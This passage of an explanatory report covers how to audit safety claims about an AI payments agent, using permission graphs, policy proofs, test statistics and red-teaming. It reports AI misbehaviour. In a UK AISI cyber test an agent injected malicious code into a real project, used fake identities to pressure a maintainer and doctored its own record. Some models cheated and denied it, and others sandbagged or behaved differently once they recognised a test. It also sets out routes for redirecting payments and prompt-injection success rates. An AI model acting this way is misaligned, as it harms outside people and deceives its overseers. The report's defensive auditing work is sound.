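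- **Payment service:** If the agent can set a supplier's bank account and request a payment to that supplier, it can send money from account A to any bank account.
- **Clerk:** If the agent can email the accounts clerk, it can get a manual payment made to any bank account, since the claim assumes that one employee can fall for a deception.

| Round | What the agent can newly bring about | Source |
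|---|---|---|
| Start | Edits to supplier records; payments to approved suppliers; emails to staff | Direct rights |
| 1 | A bank account of its choice in an approved supplier's record | Records rule |
| 1 | A manual payment to an account of its choice | Clerk rule |
| 2 | A payment from the service to an account of its choice | Payment service rule |
| 3 | Nothing | The procedure stops |

Drawn as a graph, the route through the payment service runs:

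payments agent → supplier record → payment service → unapproved account

The agent has permission to edit the record and to request a payment to a supplier on list B. Together, these two steps produce the effect that the policy forbids. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a similar danger when the US Air Force began to link its computers. The interaction between systems looked "safe" and hid the risk of connecting them.

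One working route contradicts the company's claim, and the auditor can confirm that the route works by changing a bank account and paying £1 in a copy of the system. Showing that no route exists is harder. Harrison and colleagues noted a similar imbalance in systems whose commands each perform one operation. A list of commands is a short proof that such a system is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it is safe.

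Suppose the company now restricts the agent to addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Two members of procurement must approve any change to bank details made in the database's staff screens, and the clerk may no longer make manual payments. The records rule and the clerk rule then no longer apply, so the procedure adds nothing to the agent's direct rights.

This result is only as reliable as the list of rules. For example, the company might also have an old supplier portal that sends password resets to the email address on file. The agent could change that address to one controlled by an outside accomplice, who could then use the portal to enter new bank details. Nobody would find this route by reading the agent's settings. The auditor has to ask the owners of the supplier database which other systems write to it, and then check their answers.

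Which people belong in the graph depends on how the claim describes the attacker. Harrison and colleagues recommended removing "reliable" subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. The payments claim excludes collusion between procurement staff, so the auditor can leave out any route that needs it. The clerk has to stay in the graph unless the company has removed the clerk's ability to pay.

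### What makes a check reliable

Security engineers have long had a standard for the component that makes access decisions, which they call a reference monitor. It must meet three conditions:

- It runs on every attempt at access.
- The people and programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to verify.

The idea came from US Air Force work in the early 1970s on users who deliberately attack a system. Anderson reported that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a determined attempt to get past the controls. The controls on an AI agent influenced by an attacker should be tested against such attempts, even if nobody inside the company means harm.

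The original payment check fails two of these conditions. The clerk's manual payments never went through it, and the agent could alter the supplier records it relied on. Protecting the service's code would not have helped, since the agent never had to change it. A second AI model that reviews each payment would have trouble meeting the third condition, because nobody can yet determine by inspecting a model what it will decide for every invoice.

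Checking every action before it runs doesn't have to slow an agent much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a filter that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. However, 48 hand-picked attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might try, and a filter has no effect on actions that reach a service without passing through it.

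A check must also fail safely. In Muruaga's design, the gateway blocks an action if it can't verify the agent's authority or record the decision.

### What automated policy analysis proves

A large company may have thousands of access policies, more than anyone can check by hand. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, a tool for customers of its cloud service, translates such policies into logical formulas. A solver then looks for a request q that satisfies both of these:

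Allowed(q) and Forbidden(q)

If the solver finds a request that the policy permits but should not, the auditor has a concrete example of the problem. If it proves that no such request exists, the proof covers even requests that no tester would have thought of. Amazon's customers use the tool to find data that a policy opens to outsiders, and to check whether a new version of a policy grants anything that the old one did not. Muruaga describes a similar check in Progent, a system that controls agents' privileges. Progent applies a policy change automatically if it only narrows what the agent may do, and otherwise waits for someone to approve it.

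Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing access policies, makes this kind of analysis easier. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The language has no loops, which helps keep questions about its policies decidable. Cedar's developers also wrote a mathematical model of how it reaches decisions and proved properties of that model with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The evidence that the working software matches the model comes from testing the two against each other on large numbers of generated inputs.

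Suppose the payments company proves that its policy allows pay_supplier only for suppliers on list B. The theorem is true, but the agent in the original system can still redirect the money, because the policy refers to supplier numbers and membership of list B, while the bank account is in a record that is not part of the formula. The proof also assumes that the payment service checks the policy before every payment and that the action named "pay" in the policy covers all the code that moves money. It does not cover what a clerk does after reading an email.

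Such a proof is still better design evidence than a sample of refused requests, because it covers every request in the model. The auditor should ask for the exact property, the version of the policy, and a list of the data the policy takes as given. The graph of effective permissions should include whoever can change that data.

### What configuration scans have found

Scanning an agent's code or settings is much easier than doing a full analysis. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Agent Audit, a tool that reads code without running it. The scanner produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

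These numbers suggest that developers often leave such checks out, but they don't measure the share of agents that can do something forbidden. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Several of the projects are research software, and a company might run them behind restrictions that the scan didn't cover. Nian and colleagues accept that such a finding doesn't prove that a violation will occur when the agent runs. A clean scan also wouldn't prove that no violation will occur.

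Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested how well such methods find permissions that an agent doesn't need. They collected 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each method read an agent's declared task or role and the list of its capabilities, then flagged those that seemed excessive. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of excess capabilities that the method flags):

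F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scanner that combined five simple rules had an F1 score of 0.654. Flagging every capability scored 0.601, because it has perfect recall and about 43 percent of the capabilities in the collection are excessive. The scanner found 91 percent of the excessive capabilities, but its scores imply that about half its flags were false alarms, compared with 57 percent when every capability is flagged.

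The pooled score hides large differences between the sources, as a rerun in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows:

| Source | How the researchers decided what was excessive | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two AI models agreed | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Two AI models agreed | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Two AI models agreed | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| injecagent | Tools from an attack benchmark counted as excessive | 0.750 | 0.961 |
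| sweagent | The agent did not use the capability in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | The researchers added the excess themselves | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The scanner's best result, on injecagent, is little evidence that it can judge permissions. Every configuration from that source lists the needed tool first, so a rule that flags everything after the first item scores a perfect 1.000 without reading any names. On mcp and sweagent, the scanner did slightly worse than flagging everything. The sweagent labels are also doubtful, because an agent may need a capability that it happened not to use in one run. The gains on crewai and n8n remained after the researchers' checks, but the AI models that supplied the labels agreed least on those two sources.

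Even a perfect score on *CatchBench* would not settle the payments claim, because the benchmark measures whether an agent has more permission than its task requires. The payments agent needs to edit supplier records and request payments, so a perfect detector would flag neither tool and the forbidden route would stay open. The detector would flag an unneeded right to read the canteen menu, which has no bearing on the claim. Removing excess permissions helps because it leaves fewer routes to check, but the auditor still has to compute what the remaining permissions allow in combination.

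### Blocking dangerous combinations

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* proposes a control for such combinations. A gateway outside the model records the types of action an agent takes in a session and keeps a list of pairs that must not occur together. If an agent has read confidential files, for example, the gateway can refuse a later request to send an external email, even though each action is permitted alone.

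Muruaga proves that this works if every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the list, the gateway processes requests one at a time, and the list stays fixed during the session. When the agent requests the later action in a listed pair, the earlier one is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. Longer sequences need a separate list.

The design also limits what agents can gain by passing work to each other. The receiving agent gets only the rights that its own role and the sender share, and is bound by every prohibition on either. So the payments agent couldn't use a treasury agent with wider permissions to pay someone the payments agent isn't allowed to pay.

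One set of tests used InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 attacks on agents with tools. Muruaga checked each attack against the rules without running a model. With the full list of pairs, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. Removing a single pair let 39.9 percent of them succeed. The list also did little to stop attacks that need only one permitted action, and 60.4 percent of the 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list.

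A second test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, in 609 combinations of task and attack. This is a good way to test a "cannot" claim because the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have refused. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. Success rates fell from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for attacks that deleted things and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for attacks that altered things such as calendar entries, mainly because another rule restricted the agent to actions that fit its stated task.

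Eighteen attacks still worked. In 14 of them, the harmful call was of the same type as an action the task needed, and in the other four the list lacked the relevant pair. The proof is also sound only if the tools are labelled correctly. On a third benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the software had labelled two tools that send data out as tools that only write it.

The protection also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings and by 8.6 points when simulated people could approve some of the blocked actions. All the benchmarks are artificial, Muruaga designed the attacks meant to bypass the gateway, and no program has checked the proofs.

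The gateway clears the agent's history when a session ends, so an attack spread over two sessions got through in Muruaga's own tests. This limit matters a great deal for payments, because the agent could change a supplier's bank account on Monday and pay the supplier on Tuesday. Keeping the history longer would help, but the gateway would then also block payments to any supplier whose phone number the agent had corrected, unless it could tell one kind of edit from another. Removing the agent's permission to change bank details prevents the attack across sessions without affecting the rest of the agent's work.

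## Test results as evidence

After removing the agent's permission to change bank details, the payments company may also offer the auditor test results. Suppose testers sent the agent 300 invoices written to induce it to pay an unapproved account, and it made no such payment. These results matter most if the company relies on the model to refuse such payments, or on a second AI model to review payments.

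### What a clean record can show

Let p be the probability that the agent makes a forbidden payment on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

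which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The last column below applies this bound to a large company whose agent makes 10,000 relevant decisions a day, meaning those in which it could make a forbidden payment.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Forbidden payments at that rate |
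|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 950 a day |
| 300 | 1 percent | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every 100 days |

The true rate may well be zero, but 300 clean trials cannot distinguish zero from a rate just under 1 percent.

The payments claim allows at most a 1 percent chance of any forbidden payment in six months. An agent that makes 4,000 payments a year would make about 2,000 in six months, so its failure rate would have to be below about 5 in a million per payment. To show this by testing alone, the company would need roughly 600,000 trials with no forbidden payments.

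### Where agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet in use, that the system stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. None of these assumptions is safe for an AI agent.

Testers often produce many trials by rewording a few. If the 300 invoices are variations on ten originals, and the agent treats all variations of an invoice alike, the company has effectively run ten trials and the bound is 26 percent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report a less extreme case from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. They tested whether models working on a simulated cybersecurity challenge would attack uninvolved outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, three for each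 of 100 scenarios. The bound is 1 percent if all the runs are independent, and 3 percent if runs of the same scenario always end the same way.

Agents can also affect each other's trials directly. UK AISI's *Incident Report* on an earlier set of tests describes an agent that posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

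Test cases may also differ from real ones. Clymer and colleagues warn of "black swans", inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur in use. They also point out that users may together put far more effort than the testers did into getting around a model's refusals. An attacker who adapts makes this worse by sending the agent the invoices most likely to fool it.

When an agent refuses a test task, the trial provides no evidence of how it behaves when it does the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research. If the payments agent refused to process 100 of the 300 test invoices, the company has only 200 relevant trials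 and the bound rises to 1.5 percent.

A new model version or a change of instructions makes old trials less relevant, but an agent's behaviour can also shift within one long task. Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Mythos 5 about the person it was attacking. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that this person was simulated, although the evidence available to it did not support that answer. A company that tests its agent on single invoices therefore knows little about how the agent behaves after several hours of continuous work.

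Failures can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. For the payments agent, if testers catch only half of forbidden payments, 300 apparently clean trials give a bound of 2 percent rather than 1.

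### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) considered systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing could not establish such reliability, and that extrapolating from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults would still require too much testing.

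They also rejected the popular shortcut of running several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently. A payments company might make a similar assumption about its agent and an AI reviewer. If each completed 3,000 trials without a failure, the company could bound each failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and multiply the bounds to get 1 in a million. But a convincing fake invoice could cause both models to fail. Showing that they fail independently would take about as much testing as showing directly that the pair fails less than once in a million trials.

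In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) consider an observer who has no initial reason to favour one failure rate over another and then sees a system run for some time without failing. They put the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing at only about one half. By this reasoning, 2,000 clean payments in one half-year justify roughly even odds that the next 2,000 will also be clean. An auditor who knows that the payment service blocks unapproved accounts can be much more confident, but that confidence comes from the block rather than the clean record.

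### Testing whether a model has the skill

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task when it is helped and pushed to succeed. The payments company might need one because its analysis of effective permissions covered only what systems allow the agent to do, and not whether the agent could break into the supplier database or the payment service. The company could make an inability argument, which is that the model isn't a good enough hacker to do this. Clymer and colleagues divide such arguments into six premises, each of which can be challenged.

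1. Testers have identified the strategies that users or the AI system could follow to cause the harm if nothing restricted the system. The obvious worry is a strategy that nobody on the team thought of, such as a password reset through a forgotten supplier portal.
2. The testers have designed proxy tasks, and a system that fails these tasks could not carry out any of the strategies. This is wrong if there is a route that doesn't need the tested skill. An agent that cannot find a flaw in the database software might still find a password in a shared mailbox.
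3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, for example on human demonstrations of the tasks. But it might have passed with more time or computing power.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. Clymer and colleagues regarded training on worked examples as the best method available in 2024, but failure after such training is strong evidence only about the strategies that the examples contain.
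5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it. A company that gives its agent a memory, a new tool or a newer model has to argue for this premise again.
6. The testers are about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI system are. Clymer and colleagues thought this could be difficult to justify, since testers are unlikely to find the best supporting software for every task. A developer would have to argue that improvements in such software will be too small to matter, or promise to watch for them and reassess.

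Several of these premises depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can hide what a model can do, which helps a company that wants to report that its model can't do much. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap on agents' computing power changes their measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. An auditor who doesn't know the cap, the tools and the number of attempts can't judge whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or too few resources.

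### The 2024 cyber template and what replaced it

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The template is now mainly of historical interest because it suited models that were poor at hacking, but it is still the clearest example of how to get from a broad claim to a test score.

The main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports it by listing "risk models", each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In one example, the AI system helps a person without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

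The proxy tasks for finding and exploiting weaknesses are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The developer has to explain, using expert opinion or comparison experiments, why success at these challenges is a good indicator of success in real attacks. The tests can be fully automated, involve human oversight, or measure how much the model improves people's performance. The argument succeeds if attackers who use the model still do worse on the tasks than attackers at the next level of expertise.

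Goemans and colleagues also ask the developer to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. For example, the test challenges might not represent real attacks, or the list of risk models might be incomplete. For kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the argument and a plan to respond.

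They put no number on the acceptable risk because, at the time, nobody could reliably evaluate whether a model met a numerical limit, and they thought linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than the methods had. The payments claim has the same problem, because there is no established method for converting a score on hacking challenges into a probability that the agent will misdirect money within six months.

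By spring 2026, the best models could do the kind of task that the template requires them to fail. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. A company can't avoid this problem for long by using a weaker model. According to UK AISI, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

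Developers have had to change their arguments accordingly. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as very capable at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore better at working around restrictions. Anthropic based its case for safety on the model's behavior and how closely the company monitors it, rather than on inability. It wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, although the model sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles. It also reported improvements in monitoring and alignment assessment, and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control and later on trustworthiness.

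A company whose payments agent runs on one of these models should assume that the agent may be able to break into a badly maintained supplier portal. The useful evidence is then about the portal, such as whether the agent's network rules block access to it and whether the company has fixed the portal's known weaknesses.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. A model might do this if, for instance, it reasons that a high score would lead people to restrict or retrain it. Running more trials doesn't help against sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can keep failing however many trials are run.

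UK AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. It used an auditing game, in which one team prepares several models, some of which sandbag, and another team tries to identify which ones do. The second team could not do so reliably, according to results published in December 2025. The usual countermeasure is to fine-tune the model on the task, since training rewards it for doing its best, but most companies that buy access to a model cannot fully retrain it. They depend on the developer's tests and should ask whether those included fine-tuning.

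Sandbagging can't affect a test in which the auditor submits the forbidden payment directly, because the model takes no part in it.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) notes that the best models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, and that the results lose their validity if the models then behave differently.

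Agents can find many clues in a test environment. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent would recognise a payments test much sooner if the mailbox were empty and the supplier were called "Test Supplier Ltd".

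Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure. Li and colleagues compared how well models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They found that 11.25 percent of the variance in the measurements came from which model had produced the real-use transcripts, and that this choice could change the ranking of the models under test. A prompt that helped one model recognise tests could leave another doing little better than chance. A company may therefore report low evaluation awareness only because it used a prompt that didn't suit its model.

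A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates how often it would break the rules in actual use. A model that believes it is in a simulation may break rules it would otherwise keep, because it expects no one to get hurt. A series of events in July 2026 showed that models can hold this second belief, called simulation awareness, even when their targets are real, which weakens the case for dismissing bad behaviour in tests on those grounds.

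### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models in 122 runs and gave the agent in each run a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, the institute switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents internet access.

On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project unconnected to the test. It had researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer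 refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. If that were the true rate and runs were independent, a tester who stopped after ten Mythos 5 runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

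The test was partly to blame. In several runs, incorrect instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. But some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. UK AISI also acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

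These tests of skill required the permissive conditions that let the agent reach outsiders. The institute now plans tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each challenge by the intended route. It also concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A company testing whether its payments agent can misdirect money should likewise use a copy of the system with no connection to real accounts.

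### What the model said and what it did

During the incident, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In an October 2026 study, Järviniemi and colleagues examined whether better information would have made it stop.

They used a feature of long tasks called compaction, in which software replaces an agent's earlier work with a summary so that the model can continue. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim". Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. From each version, they did two separate things:

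- They let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another AI system inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

Once the researchers had added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

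Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it argued that a fair challenge must have a solution, so the person it was attacking must be part of the challenge. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training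 had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data needed to confirm this.

The results call for caution, partly because the replays were simulated. A model that doubted its surroundings in a replay was therefore right. The researchers argue that it still gave bad evidence for its doubt, which seems fair, but a doubtful model might act differently if its actions had real results. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The order not to attack appeared in a summary of earlier work, whereas a company would normally put it in the model's main instructions. None of these limitations explains why the same model, with the same information, called the attack harmful in one setting and went ahead with it in the other.

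Asking a model whether it would pay an unapproved supplier is therefore no substitute for testing it. Models' accounts of what they have already done may be no more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another UK AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Two clean records with different causes

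To measure how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the 100 simulated scenarios in which Opus 5.5 had its clean record. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main reason its reasoning gave for not trying.

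| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
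| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Some of these rates need adjusting before anyone relies on them. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in longer runs. In 89 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The researchers still treat its attacks as important evidence because the attacks broke the task's rules even if everything was simulated. Models' reasoning also sometimes treats real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of such reasoning in 0.76 percent of its internal use.

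GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have clean records, with upper bounds of 0.6 and 1 percent if all runs were independent. But GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. Mythos 5 often held back for similar reasons, and in one run it had trouble opening an email account and passing GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. An agent inside a company usually has a working email account already, so the 0.6 percent bound is weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 would do there. The obvious next test is to supply the missing accounts and run the scenarios again.

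Opus 5.5 held back mainly for the reasons a company would want, but it may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 percent of its runs, but it identified that purpose 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's later models mentioned the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. More runs of the same scenarios would lower the 1 percent bound but wouldn't separate these two causes. Separating them would require scenarios that Opus 5.5 does not recognise as tests, or evidence of how it behaves in real work.

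## Red-team reports as evidence

Repeating fixed scenarios does not show what an attacker could do by changing tactics until something works. To test for this, a company can hire a red team, which is a group of people or programs that look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. The payments company might give a team a copy of its system and 200 hours to move £1 from account A to an unapproved bank account.

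If the red team gets the agent to make a forbidden payment under the conditions the claim covers, the claim is false. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The auditor still has to check that the payment happened. An agent may report a payment that it never made, so the team should show the money arriving in the test system's ledger.

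If the team fails, the claim gains support only to the extent that the team would have found a route had there been one.

### What a failed search is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate that support. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, they multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by

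[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a red team has a 0.9 chance of breaking an unsafe system (q₁) and a 0.1 chance of breaking a safe one (q₀). One campaign that fails to break the system then cuts the odds that it is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is 0.85, the same result cuts the odds by only a third, because the team would usually have broken a safe system too.

For a "cannot" claim, q₀ should be close to zero, since nobody can make a forbidden payment in a system with no route to one. The value of a failed search then depends almost entirely on q₁, the team's chance of finding a route if one exists. A failed search cuts the odds that a route exists to a tenth of their previous value if q₁ is 90 percent, but only to nine-tenths if q₁ is 10 percent.

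To estimate q₁, the company needs a positive control, which is a system it knows to be unsafe. The payments company could prepare several copies of its system, restore the agent's permission to change bank details in some of them, and see how often teams find the route without a hint. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A planted weakness may be easier to find than a real one, so this estimate could be too high.

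Companies can also overstate the number of campaigns. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and learns from each, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, for example with a different person who knows nothing about the first person's work.

### How success accumulates

Within a campaign, the attacker needs only one attempt to work. By the same reasoning as for clean trials, if each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

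1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 99 percent | over 99.9 percent |

If 1 percent of attempts succeed, an attacker who sends 100 invoices has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden payment. To keep that chance within the 1 percent that the payments claim allows, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

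A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for one attack method and 31 percent for another. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. An attack that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

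The formula applies to one attack on one goal, and it can predict too much success if p is an average over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from security company Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. With p at 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The predictions are probably too high because some targets were much harder than others, so extra attempts on them achieved little. Even so, anyone who saw only the 4.7 percent would badly underestimate how often an attacker succeeds with many attempts.

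*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent when testers tried each attack 25 times. Some tasks succeeded far more often than others, and their consequences ranged from a harmless email to the theft of a user's files. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate result for each prohibited action.

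Attackers who learn can do better than the formula predicts. In the same experiments, the strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time on a Claude model from 2024, while the best attack the red team developed for that model worked 81 percent. Those rates are out of date, but an agent that withstands a list of old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

### Two public competitions

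In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with explicit policies and simulated tools, and participants did not know which model they faced. AI systems judged the results, and experts from the British and American government institutes handled appeals.

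Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 led an agent to break its policy. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants found violations of every targeted kind. Attacks aimed at prohibited actions succeeded 4.2 percent of the time when participants addressed the agent directly, and 36.8 percent when they placed the attack in material the agent read. The payments agent is exposed to the second kind of attack whenever it opens an invoice.

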